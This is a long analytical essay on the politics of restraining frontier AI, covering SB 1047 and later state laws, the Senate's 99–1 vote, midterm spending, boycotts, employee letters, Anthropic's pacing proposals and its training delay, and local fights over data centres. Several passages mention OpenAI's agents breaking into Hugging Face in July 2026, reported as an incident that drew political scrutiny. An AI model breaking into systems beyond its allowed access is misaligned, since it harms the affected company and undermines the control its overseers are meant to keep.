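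### California's veto and the laws that followed

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. The legislature passed it in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security.

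That objection has some merit, but a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also relies on a computing threshold. The more important difference is that SB 53 mainly requires reports, while SB 1047 would have exposed developers to lawsuits and required them to be able to shut down their models. The public was no more opposed to safeguards in 2024 than in 2025. Culpepper's theory would predict the veto, because the issue mattered a great deal to a few companies and very little to most voters.

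New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which imposes broadly similar duties. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. LaCasse notes that neither bill contains the kill switch from SB 1047.

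California has therefore moved from asking developers to describe their own precautions to asking outsiders to check them. This is progress for people who want oversight, and it came as attention to AI was growing. But an assessment slows a developer only if somebody can act on a bad result, and the first deadline is more than a year away. The state's law is binding but currently sets no clear limit on what a company may train.

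### The Senate's 99–1 vote

The AI industry suffered its worst defeat in Congress in 2025, when it asked for too much: a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Republicans added the ban to President Trump's budget bill, and the House of Representatives passed the bill with the ban in it, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to take it out.

The margin makes senators look more united than they were. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. The ban's opponents included Republican governors, state attorneys general and child safety groups, and many wanted to protect state laws that had nothing to do with frontier AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, for example, was worried about a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations. *AI Accountability Agenda* credits the ban's defeat to a coalition that Senator Markey assembled, but his own office published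 it, so it probably overstates his role.

The industry lost the vote even though few Americans were following an AI clause in a huge budget bill, which complicates the idea that business wins whenever the public isn't paying attention. It lost because the ban threatened the powers of state officials who had influence of their own, and public opinion helped by making the ban awkward to defend. Removing a clause was also easier than passing a new law, which may be why the Senate that voted 99–1 has not been as united in favour of any limit on AI.

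Efforts to block state AI laws continued after the vote. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a temporary ban on them that September, and Trump later signed an executive order that sought to limit them. In a poll commissioned by Demand Progress, about six in ten Democratic voters said they would be less likely to support a Democrat in Congress who voted to block state laws, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* (2025). House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries nevertheless avoided taking a position. He may have judged, sensibly, that people who tell a pollster they would be "less likely" to support someone seldom change their vote over it.

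### Money in the 2026 midterms

In February Anthropic, a frontier developer, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This was the largest known gift to the safety side, and about a fifth of what Leading the Future, the industry's political network, had started with.

The Democrats' win in the midterms doesn't show which side's money worked. Leading the Future supports friendly candidates in both parties, and a donor who backs likely winners will have a good record whether or not the money made any difference. Money also can't guarantee a win in a race that voters follow closely. Gelman mentions the 2025 election for mayor of New York, which Andrew Cuomo lost despite support from rich donors.

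Political money may have more influence by keeping an issue quiet than by deciding elections. Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, a network funded by cryptocurrency companies, whose 2024 advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency and instead attacked or praised candidates on other subjects. Politicians still understood that opposing the industry could bring such advertisements against them. A legislator who fears a similar campaign has a reason to avoid a strict AI bill even if every voter in the district would support it, and election results wouldn't show that influence.

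The change of power could help campaigners in another way. Before the election, House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI that could demand documents and testimony. Jeffries was reportedly open to it, though Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might resist losing jurisdiction. Representative Bill Foster, who is leading the effort with Ted Lieu, told Politico that AI is often the top issue for the voters he meets. In an early summer poll, however, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. Concern may have grown since then, but people who seek out a congressman to talk about AI are also not a random sample of voters.

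### The superintelligence ban and the politicians who avoided it

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest of any bill in Congress to what campaigners for a halt want. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Drafting such a ban is difficult because nobody has built a superintelligence, and the law has to define which earlier systems are too close to one. Reason magazine complained in a headline that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. By November, Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

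In *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, Axios reported that none of the nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates it asked embraced Sanders's call for AI companies to stop building machines that people can't control. About half did not reply, including Newsom, Kamala Harris and Pete Buttigieg. Rahm Emanuel came closest to criticizing the idea, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

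Almost nobody attacked Sanders either, which suggests that these politicians see risks in both supporting and opposing a halt. Supporting one would antagonise donors and invite the charge of surrendering to China, while opposing one would mean defending unpopular companies in a debate that might look very different by 2028. They risk little by staying silent while so few people vote on the issue. The pollster Adam Carlson thought some of them were waiting for the midterm results.

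Many of the same politicians were much bolder about data centres, and candidates in both parties supported pausing their construction. Sanders was the first member of Congress to call for such a pause, in late 2025, when most Democrats who were asked said no. His proposed ban on superintelligence could gain support in the same way, but voters can see data centres near their homes, and local officials can refuse one without solving the problem of foreign competition.

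Markey's agenda shows how unease about the pace of AI turns into bills on other issues. It cites a poll in which most Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and concludes that "Congress must regulate AI now". Its proposals cover workers, children, discrimination, health care, data centres and taxes. They include a right to appeal to a human after an automated dismissal and limits on what chatbots can do to keep children talking. These are serious problems, and the agenda tells the story of a person who suffered from each. None of the bills would limit the training of frontier models.

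President Trump's tone changed during the autumn. On 14 September he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Then on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He had stopped dismissing the danger, which counts as attention, but he had not promised to restrict anything. Public concern may have softened his language, but so may warnings from chief executives whose companies he wants to succeed.

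### A ban and a delay in Europe

In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. But the amendment also loosened the Act by giving companies more time to comply with its rules on high-risk AI, which includes software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), those rules will apply in two stages, in December 2027 and August 2028.

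One explanation is that nudification has visible victims. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, digitally undress women and children in photographs, and many of the targets spoke out. By contrast, someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program rarely finds out why. Markey's agenda includes the case of a Massachusetts woman whom a landlord turned down because of an algorithm's score, although she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. She learned the reason and sued, which most people in her position can't do.

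But the two measures also differ in who would bear their costs. Hardly any respectable company depends on making fake nudes, so no one influential lobbied against the ban. The high-risk rules affect thousands of employers, banks and manufacturers, and the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready. A ban on one plainly harmful use is also far simpler to write and enforce. Because the measures differ in so many ways, we can't tell from the amendment how much the victims mattered. The victims probably explain why the ban reached the agenda so quickly, and the lack of opposition explains why it passed so easily.

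Other cases suggest that public support for regulation depends more on having someone to blame than on having identifiable victims. Few people could name anyone whom Facebook's data leak or American surveillance had hurt, yet both scandals increased support for regulation. Frontier AI had a similar incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. There was an identifiable company to blame, and Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called its conduct "reckless". A law against repeating that particular mistake would be fairly easy to support. But a limit on training more capable models would cost every frontier developer a great deal, and they would fight it in ways the makers of nudification apps never could.

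## How pressure reaches AI companies directly

Congress can take years to agree on a limit, but a company can adopt one as soon as its executives decide to. Campaigners therefore also press AI developers directly, through the customers, employees, investors and business clients that developers depend on.

### When a company gives way

The political scientist Joseph Luders studied how businesses in the American South responded to the civil rights movement. In *The Economics of Movement Success* (2006), he explained their decisions by comparing disruption cost with concession cost. A company gives way when holding out would cost it more than granting the demand.

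In February 1960, for example, black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at Woolworth's whites-only lunch counter and kept coming back. Other shoppers stayed away, and serving everyone would have cost the store little. The store opened the counter to black customers that July. The same students could have done much less damage to a textile mill that sold its cloth in other states.

Businesses like that store, with a lot to lose from disruption and little to lose by conceding, tend to accommodate a movement. Those in the opposite position resist. A business that would lose a lot either way wavers, and one that would lose little either way copies its neighbours. A frontier developer could be in any of these positions, depending on the demand. It would lose little by dropping a minor contract, but a great deal by halting training while its rivals continued.

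The model is easy to misuse. Outsiders rarely know either cost in advance, and after a concession they may simply assume that the disruption cost more. Executives may also concede because campaigners have persuaded them, regardless of either cost.

### An illustrative calculation

*美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a report from the Chinese finance portal 金融界, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion at the end of October. The other figures in this example are assumptions.

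Suppose a developer of this size expects its next model to raise revenue by a third, or $27 billion a year ($2.25 billion a month). A six-week delay would postpone about $3.4 billion of that revenue, and a six-month halt would postpone $13.5 billion. If rivals kept going and took a tenth of the developer's existing revenue for a year, it would lose another $8.1 billion, for a total of $21.6 billion. By comparison, a customer who cancels a $20 monthly subscription for a year costs the developer $240.

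| Demand | Assumed concession cost | Cancellations needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Give up one small contract | $9 million | 37,500 |
| Delay the next model by six weeks | $3.4 billion | 14 million |
| Halt alone for six months | $21.6 billion | 90 million |

The result depends heavily on how much revenue the new model would add. If it raised revenue by only a tenth, about 4 million cancellations would cost the company as much as the six-week delay. That would still be a huge boycott, and it would have to last a year.

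### Customers and business clients

Boycotts rarely work mainly by reducing sales. The sociologist Brayden King, who studied American boycotts between 1990 and 2005, found that companies were more likely to concede when the press covered the boycott heavily and when their sales or reputation had already been falling. Even so, most did not concede. On this evidence, a struggling developer would be a better target than one whose revenue is growing quickly.

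The QuitGPT campaign began urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions in February 2026. Its first complaint was a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group that supports President Trump. The boycott grew at the end of the month, when OpenAI agreed to supply models to the Pentagon for classified work. Within days, OpenAI changed the agreement to state more clearly that the Pentagon could not use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Lawyers, journalists and AI company employees had also criticised the deal, so the change can't be attributed to the boycott alone.

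Many of the people who left ChatGPT moved to another frontier developer. Anthropic's Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend. A boycott of one company can punish it for a particular decision, but it doesn't slow the field if customers take their money to a rival training equally powerful models.

Business clients have more bargaining power than individual subscribers. A client that spends $100 million a year is worth as much as about 417,000 subscribers in the example, and a few dozen purchasing managers are easier to organise than millions of people. Business clients might well demand better security after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they have little reason to demand that the next model arrive later, because they are paying for a tool they expect to improve.

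### Employees

Developers can replace a lost subscriber more easily than a leading researcher. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, cites the argument that AI workers have bargaining power because demand for them exceeds supply. A shared culture has also helped them organise.

Employees had their best-known success at Google in 2018. About 4,000 signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, although executives hoped it would lead to much larger ones. Google could give it up at little cost, and its engineers would have been expensive to replace.

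The victory had limited effects. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Nobody could compel Google to keep the weapons pledge its employees had won, and the company removed it from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

Employees had much less success against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government that Google shares with Amazon. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google's contract prevents it from withdrawing its services. Google also fired about 50 workers after sit-ins in 2024. Reis sees some evidence that employees at large AI companies resist military work less than they used to.

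In July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", would require very little of their own companies, since it did not ask any of them to slow down. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) counted more than 1,100 signatures, and a day after the statement was published, Nolan (2026) gave a higher figure in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said that they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one.

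Some of the bosses signed the letter too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so it is misleading to describe it as workers confronting their bosses. Critics asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work that it could, in theory, stop on its own. Experts whom Nolan cites say that no lab can credibly slow down alone, so they want a neutral party to verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone. That is a good argument for government action, but it also allows an employee to sign the letter and then go back to building the next model.

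### Investors

In *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), Brayden King and Sarah Soule examined 342 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990, all reported in The New York Times. For each protest, they compared the company's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movement. Shares fell by an average of about a tenth of a percent for every paragraph of coverage. Protests about workers or consumers lowered share prices more than other protests did, while companies that had already received heavy coverage saw smaller falls.

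A tenth of a percent of Anthropic's market value at the end of November was about $1.3 billion, about the same as the loss from 5.5 million year-long cancellations in the illustrative example. A newspaper paragraph is unlikely to lower the company's value by that much, because the press already writes about it constantly and its investors know that some people think its product could kill everyone. A fall in the share price is also a loss to shareholders, and doesn't directly reduce what the company can spend on training.

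Listed developers have reasons to care about their share price, since they use shares to pay employees and may want to sell more of them. But investors can also press a company to go faster, and those who bought Anthropic's shares because they expect enormous growth would probably object to a long halt.

Large reserves protect developers from campaigns that try to drain their funds. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It needs much of that money for computing, but the full amount would cover the loss from a million cancelled subscriptions for more than 300 years.

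### Reputation

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters to get the company to stop developing more powerful AI. Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, asking its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would stop if the other developers did. The strikes had almost no financial cost for anyone except the strikers. Both men received press coverage, but neither company stopped developing more powerful AI.

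In January 2026 Hassabis told an interviewer that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country also paused, which is close to what Trazzi had asked for. But the hunger strike may not have influenced his answer, since he was responding to a direct question four months later and had long worried about the risks.

Reputation probably affects developers most through hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers or the media sometimes create similar pressure, and calls the process a "Race to the Top".

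In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but notes that it could mislead rivals. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may claim to care about a safety practice, and a rival may then overestimate how many recruits really do. This would be a small case of preference falsification that happens to improve safety. Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that Anthropic's attempt to build superintelligence first also encourages competitors to build it faster, while Anthropic's own safety standards remain woefully inadequate.

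A reputation for caution also makes a company easier to criticise. Critics can compare Anthropic's warnings with its training schedule, so a resignation like Jacob Coxon's was more embarrassing for it than it would have been for a developer that had never promised restraint.

However, AI companies can solve many reputational problems cheaply. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that Anthropic has pledged to cover electricity price increases caused by its data centres. The pledge addresses a complaint that many voters share, and it does not affect AI training.

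### What happened in 43 disputes over AI

Pi and colleagues looked for patterns across a wider range of disputes. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and found 296 results. They added cases from news coverage and two earlier academic collections, then removed duplicates and unsuitable results, leaving 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped at 43, when further cases added nothing new to their categories.

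One researcher coded all the cases, and two others each checked half. They recorded who complained and about what, how the organisation responded, and the outcome. They disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and settled these by discussing them and finding more documents.

The organisations under challenge included governments, hospitals and companies. They responded in six ways:

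- They denied responsibility. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.
- They denied the harm or played it down. An eating disorder charity's vice-president accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, and backed down once evidence confirmed them.
- They disputed the right to challenge them. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York, claimed that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it.
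- They defended the system. Boris Johnson called the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020 "robust".
- They withheld information. Idaho claimed that its formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret.
- They made small concessions or delayed larger ones. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace the formula and had still not finished in 2026.

Pi and colleagues sorted the outcomes into four kinds. Some individuals received compensation or had a decision corrected. Some organisations changed or withdrew a system. Wider reforms included an American law against fake sexual images and restrictions that the chatbot company Character.AI placed on minors before any of the lawsuits against it had ended. In other cases little or nothing changed, as with the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

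Campaigners won fastest when the harm was obvious, one organisation was clearly to blame and it had an alternative it could easily adopt. The British government, for example, abandoned its grading algorithm in favour of teachers' assessments within days of publishing the results. Organisations weighed what they would lose by complying against what they would lose by resisting, and Pi and colleagues found that this could matter at least as much as publicity. Their finding resembles Luders's model, although they reached it by coding cases rather than testing his theory.

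The pause letter had none of these advantages. The harm it warned of lay in the future, and its signatories were challenging the business plans of an entire industry. In such cases Pi and colleagues recommend collecting evidence and winning procedural safeguards before demanding a system's withdrawal. This is sensible for someone fighting a faulty benefits system, who can document the harm as it happens, but people who fear extinction can't wait for equivalent evidence. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack may provide some, however.

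Law could also impose costs that publicity could not. After a copyright lawsuit, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and to destroy pirated books. The payment equals what it would lose from more than six million year-long cancellations in the illustrative example. European regulators fined Clearview AI, but the company has largely avoided paying because it has no office or assets in Europe.

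The 43 cases can't show how often campaigns against AI succeed, because Pi and colleagues chose them for variety and relied on public records, which could have missed quiet complaints and concessions. Very few involve the training of frontier models. The cases are better evidence of how organisations resist than of a frontier developer's chances of winning.

### Amodei's proposals in September and November

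Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly and proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so that they could check its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, and White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported that major developers backed the call.

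Amodei went further on 30 November and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would let the government block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. It would also limit how fast AI could build better AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes this limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model for its own AI research.

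Anthropic had also acted alone, postponing pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei said it would wait longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory by then. More than 100 technical employees moved from work on advancing the frontier to projects that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on improving later ones.

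These are real concessions, but they are small compared with what campaigners want. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day wait, he raised the lower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) thought the delay should be considered together with Anthropic's other sacrifices, especially moving so many researchers.

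### Why Anthropic delayed

Amodei gave reasons other than public pressure for his September essay and Anthropic's delay, although the company announced the delay during an autumn of protests and alarming headlines. In September he cited the growing speed of AI-driven research and the Hugging Face attack, both from the summer. Coxon's resignation four days before the essay appeared may have hastened it, but Amodei was already moving towards its main argument. He had called for binding safety tests in June and signed the employees' letter in July.

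Amodei gave safety as the reason for the delay. He said that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company's history makes this plausible. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, so no mass campaign on frontier AI can have caused that earlier delay.

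Security would have been a good reason for these precautions even if the public had been indifferent. Anyone who steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it, and Anthropic loses its advantage. The security motive is hard to separate from commercial interest because the same precautions protect both the public and the company's most valuable asset.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points to a less flattering commercial motive. When Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares, and a company in the lead benefits if everyone slows down. This motive is a good reason to distrust a leading company's plan for the whole industry, but it explains a unilateral delay less well. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may instead have been able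 to risk the delay because it was ahead, whereas a company in third place would have felt unable to.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, and MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reported further gains the next day. Investors may not have welcomed the delay, since 金融界 linked the first part of the rise to rumours of strong revenue. But the rise suggests that investors care more about a successful developer's growth than about a six-week delay, so a short delay may cost such a developer less than the illustrative example assumes.

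Public pressure could still have worked indirectly, by making researchers more uneasy about their work or by persuading Amodei that strict laws were coming. Internal records from before and after September might show whether either happened. On the public evidence, safety judgement and security best explain the delay, and Anthropic's commercial strength made it easier. Campaigners may also have influenced it, but the public evidence doesn't prove that they did.

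### Campaigners who would rather press governments

Many campaigners think that no amount of direct pressure can make a developer stop. For this reason, PauseAI aims its main demand, an international treaty, at governments. Anthropic describes the same obstacle when it says that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (repeated in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). According to a Fudan University summary, Anthropic would want any pause to cover well-resourced labs in several countries, with effective verification.

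A common limit would reduce each company's concession cost. In the illustrative example, a six-month halt costs a developer $21.6 billion if it stops alone but $13.5 billion if its rivals stop too, because it keeps its existing customers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed such a limit, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would help but be less effective than other proposals, partly because developers could manipulate the measure (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate hard with China for a slowdown (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

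Reis doubts that governments will do what campaigners ask, because states often gain power from their large companies and so have reason to rely on them rather than restrain them. This is a reason to organise employees as well as lobby officials. Someone who accepts both Reis's view of governments and PauseAI's view of companies has very few ways left to apply pressure.

Governments can compel AI developers to act. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The officials were responding to what the models could do, not to a boycott or a march, and they restricted access to finished models without stopping the training of new ones.

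## Local opposition to data centres

Unlike a training run, a data centre needs several official permissions. Local rules must allow it on its site, and it needs water for cooling, a grid connection or its own power plant, and often a permit for generator exhaust. A town council, county board or state environment department can stop a project by refusing one of these. *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 500 American towns and counties were blocking or restricting data centres by August 2026.

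Planners measure data centres by the electricity they draw. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, and the largest AI campuses now planned would use more than that.

### How residents stop a project

Fortune (2026) describes a 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina. The developer asked officials to rezone the land, which gave residents a public decision to organise against. They protested, and one of them, Lorraine McAvoy, said that "the consumers of the utility", not the developer, would pay for new infrastructure. The developer eventually withdrew.

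Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) explain in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that developers increasingly withdraw proposals before a formal vote, so that opponents elsewhere have no public rejection to cite. The developers can then try a friendlier county, submit a revised design or choose a site that needs approval from fewer officials.

Residents can also delay a project that a rich company is determined to build. Oracle wants a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, as part of Stargate, the building programme that supplies OpenAI. In November 2025 the developers applied to power it with two gas-fired plants. They asked for a limit of just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for each plant, which would avoid the stricter permit required for bigger polluters. The state's environment department calculated that the plants could emit up to 521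 and 388 tons. In March 2026 it postponed its decision by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments and the developers' plans to change their applications.

Three days earlier, the State Land Office had refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land. Oracle switched from turbines to cleaner fuel cells in April, but these needed the same pipeline, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of its route. Oracle told investors in June that customers would get the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there before 2029. They say organised opposition slowed every step, though the developers' optimistic permit applications and a missing historic preservation approval also caused delays.

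### The November 2026 ballots

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry won one of them, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 measures and Illinois had seven, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). The measures differ greatly in their legal effects.

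| Type of measure | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | Bars new data centres from the community |
| Size cap | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Bars data centres that use more than 25 megawatts |
| Voter approval | One community in Wisconsin | Requires a vote on any development costing more than $450 million |
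| Refusal to open a site | Eldorado Valley Transfer Area, Nevada | Rejects a proposal to allow data centres there |
| Advisory question | One community in New Jersey and some in Illinois | Tells officials what voters want, without binding them |

The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, says that voters everywhere else either banned construction or halted all planned facilities, but some places held only advisory votes, which could do neither. The bans and caps do limit development. One Ohio town's cap is 25 megawatts, a fortieth of the power a gigawatt campus would use.

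Mahoney reports that 77% of voters on ballot measures rejected data centres. That figure isn't representative of the country, because residents had put more than half of the measures on the ballot, presumably in places where opposition was already strong. But polls with wider samples also find majorities against local construction. A Fox News poll cited by Axios found that 70% of voters opposed building an AI data centre in their community. An October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

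Opposition has probably grown. In late 2025 Ipsos found that nearly half of Americans did not want a new data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* (2026). Now 70% of voters oppose one nearby. The pollsters asked different questions, so the gap between these results doesn't measure the growth. By contrast, only 30% of Americans told Quinnipiac that developers should stop building powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety.

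The issue also seems to matter more to voters than AI in general does, but its effect on election results is less clear. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In September, Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections.

### Local, state and national moratoria

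Most moratoria on data centres are local and temporary. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months so that officials could write rules, and Independence County, Arkansas, paused it until the end of 2031 to protect its water supply. Independence County had not received a proposal when it acted, and neither had Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month pause because developers had approached its neighbours. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in the next town, across the state line. Local governments evidently expect projects to move, and some impose pauses in advance.

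On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. It halts, for up to a year, new projects that need more than 50 megawatts while the state writes rules to protect its environment and electricity grid (ABC11, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). Some lawmakers think the pause is too weak, and by early December a bill with stringent permanent regulations was on its way to Hochul (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit and a statewide pause on grid connections, which may still let developers build if they generate their own power. Most other governors and legislatures have hesitated to copy New York (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026).

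In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed moratoria because they covered places where hardly anyone planned to build. The four Indiana counties they name had no data centres, and Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban in April, had less than five megawatts planned. Events in New York and Texas have since made that argument out of date. According to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), large projects seeking more than 12 gigawatts in total were waiting for grid connections in New York when Hochul signed her order, although not all of them were data centres.

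Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium on data centres, and Ocasio-Cortez leads the House bill for one. Developers could not avoid it by moving to another state, but they could still go abroad. After the midterms, some senior House Democrats also urged a national pause. President Trump would be very unlikely to sign such a bill. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports that he said communities opposed to data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor".

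### What the neighbours want

Most opponents have local reasons. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* lists higher utility bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people almost always bring up utility bills and data centres when he knocks on their doors. He also objects that companies choose poor and mostly Black communities for their sites. Neither the report nor Davis mentions fear of advanced AI.

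Some protesters connect data centres with AI itself. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, describe "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" graffiti on an AI research institute in Montréal, and protest posters showing everything from killer robots to figures on chatbots' water use. They argue that it is often unclear which technology such protests oppose. This vagueness helps a coalition grow, because a resident worried about her well and a student worried about extinction can protest together, but it becomes a problem when the coalition has to decide which concessions to accept.

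A company can meet many of the local complaints without giving up any computing power. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it back to the city for $10 a year. Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker support a bill to make data centres cover their own energy costs, which would require roughly what Anthropic has pledged on electricity prices. Noise and lost farmland are harder to remedy with money, and a company that builds its own gas plant to spare the grid may provoke a new dispute over air pollution, as Oracle did in New Mexico.

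The coalition's leaders are divided on frontier AI. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed Axios to her data centre bill but declined to comment on Sanders's call to halt the technology itself. Representative Ro Khanna supports a pause on construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin but did not directly address Sanders's call. Campaigners who fear superintelligence can therefore expect help with blocking data centres, but cannot assume those allies support a limit on training. The help could still be valuable, because a refused permit has the same effect on computing capacity whatever the motive.

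### Who counts the cancelled projects

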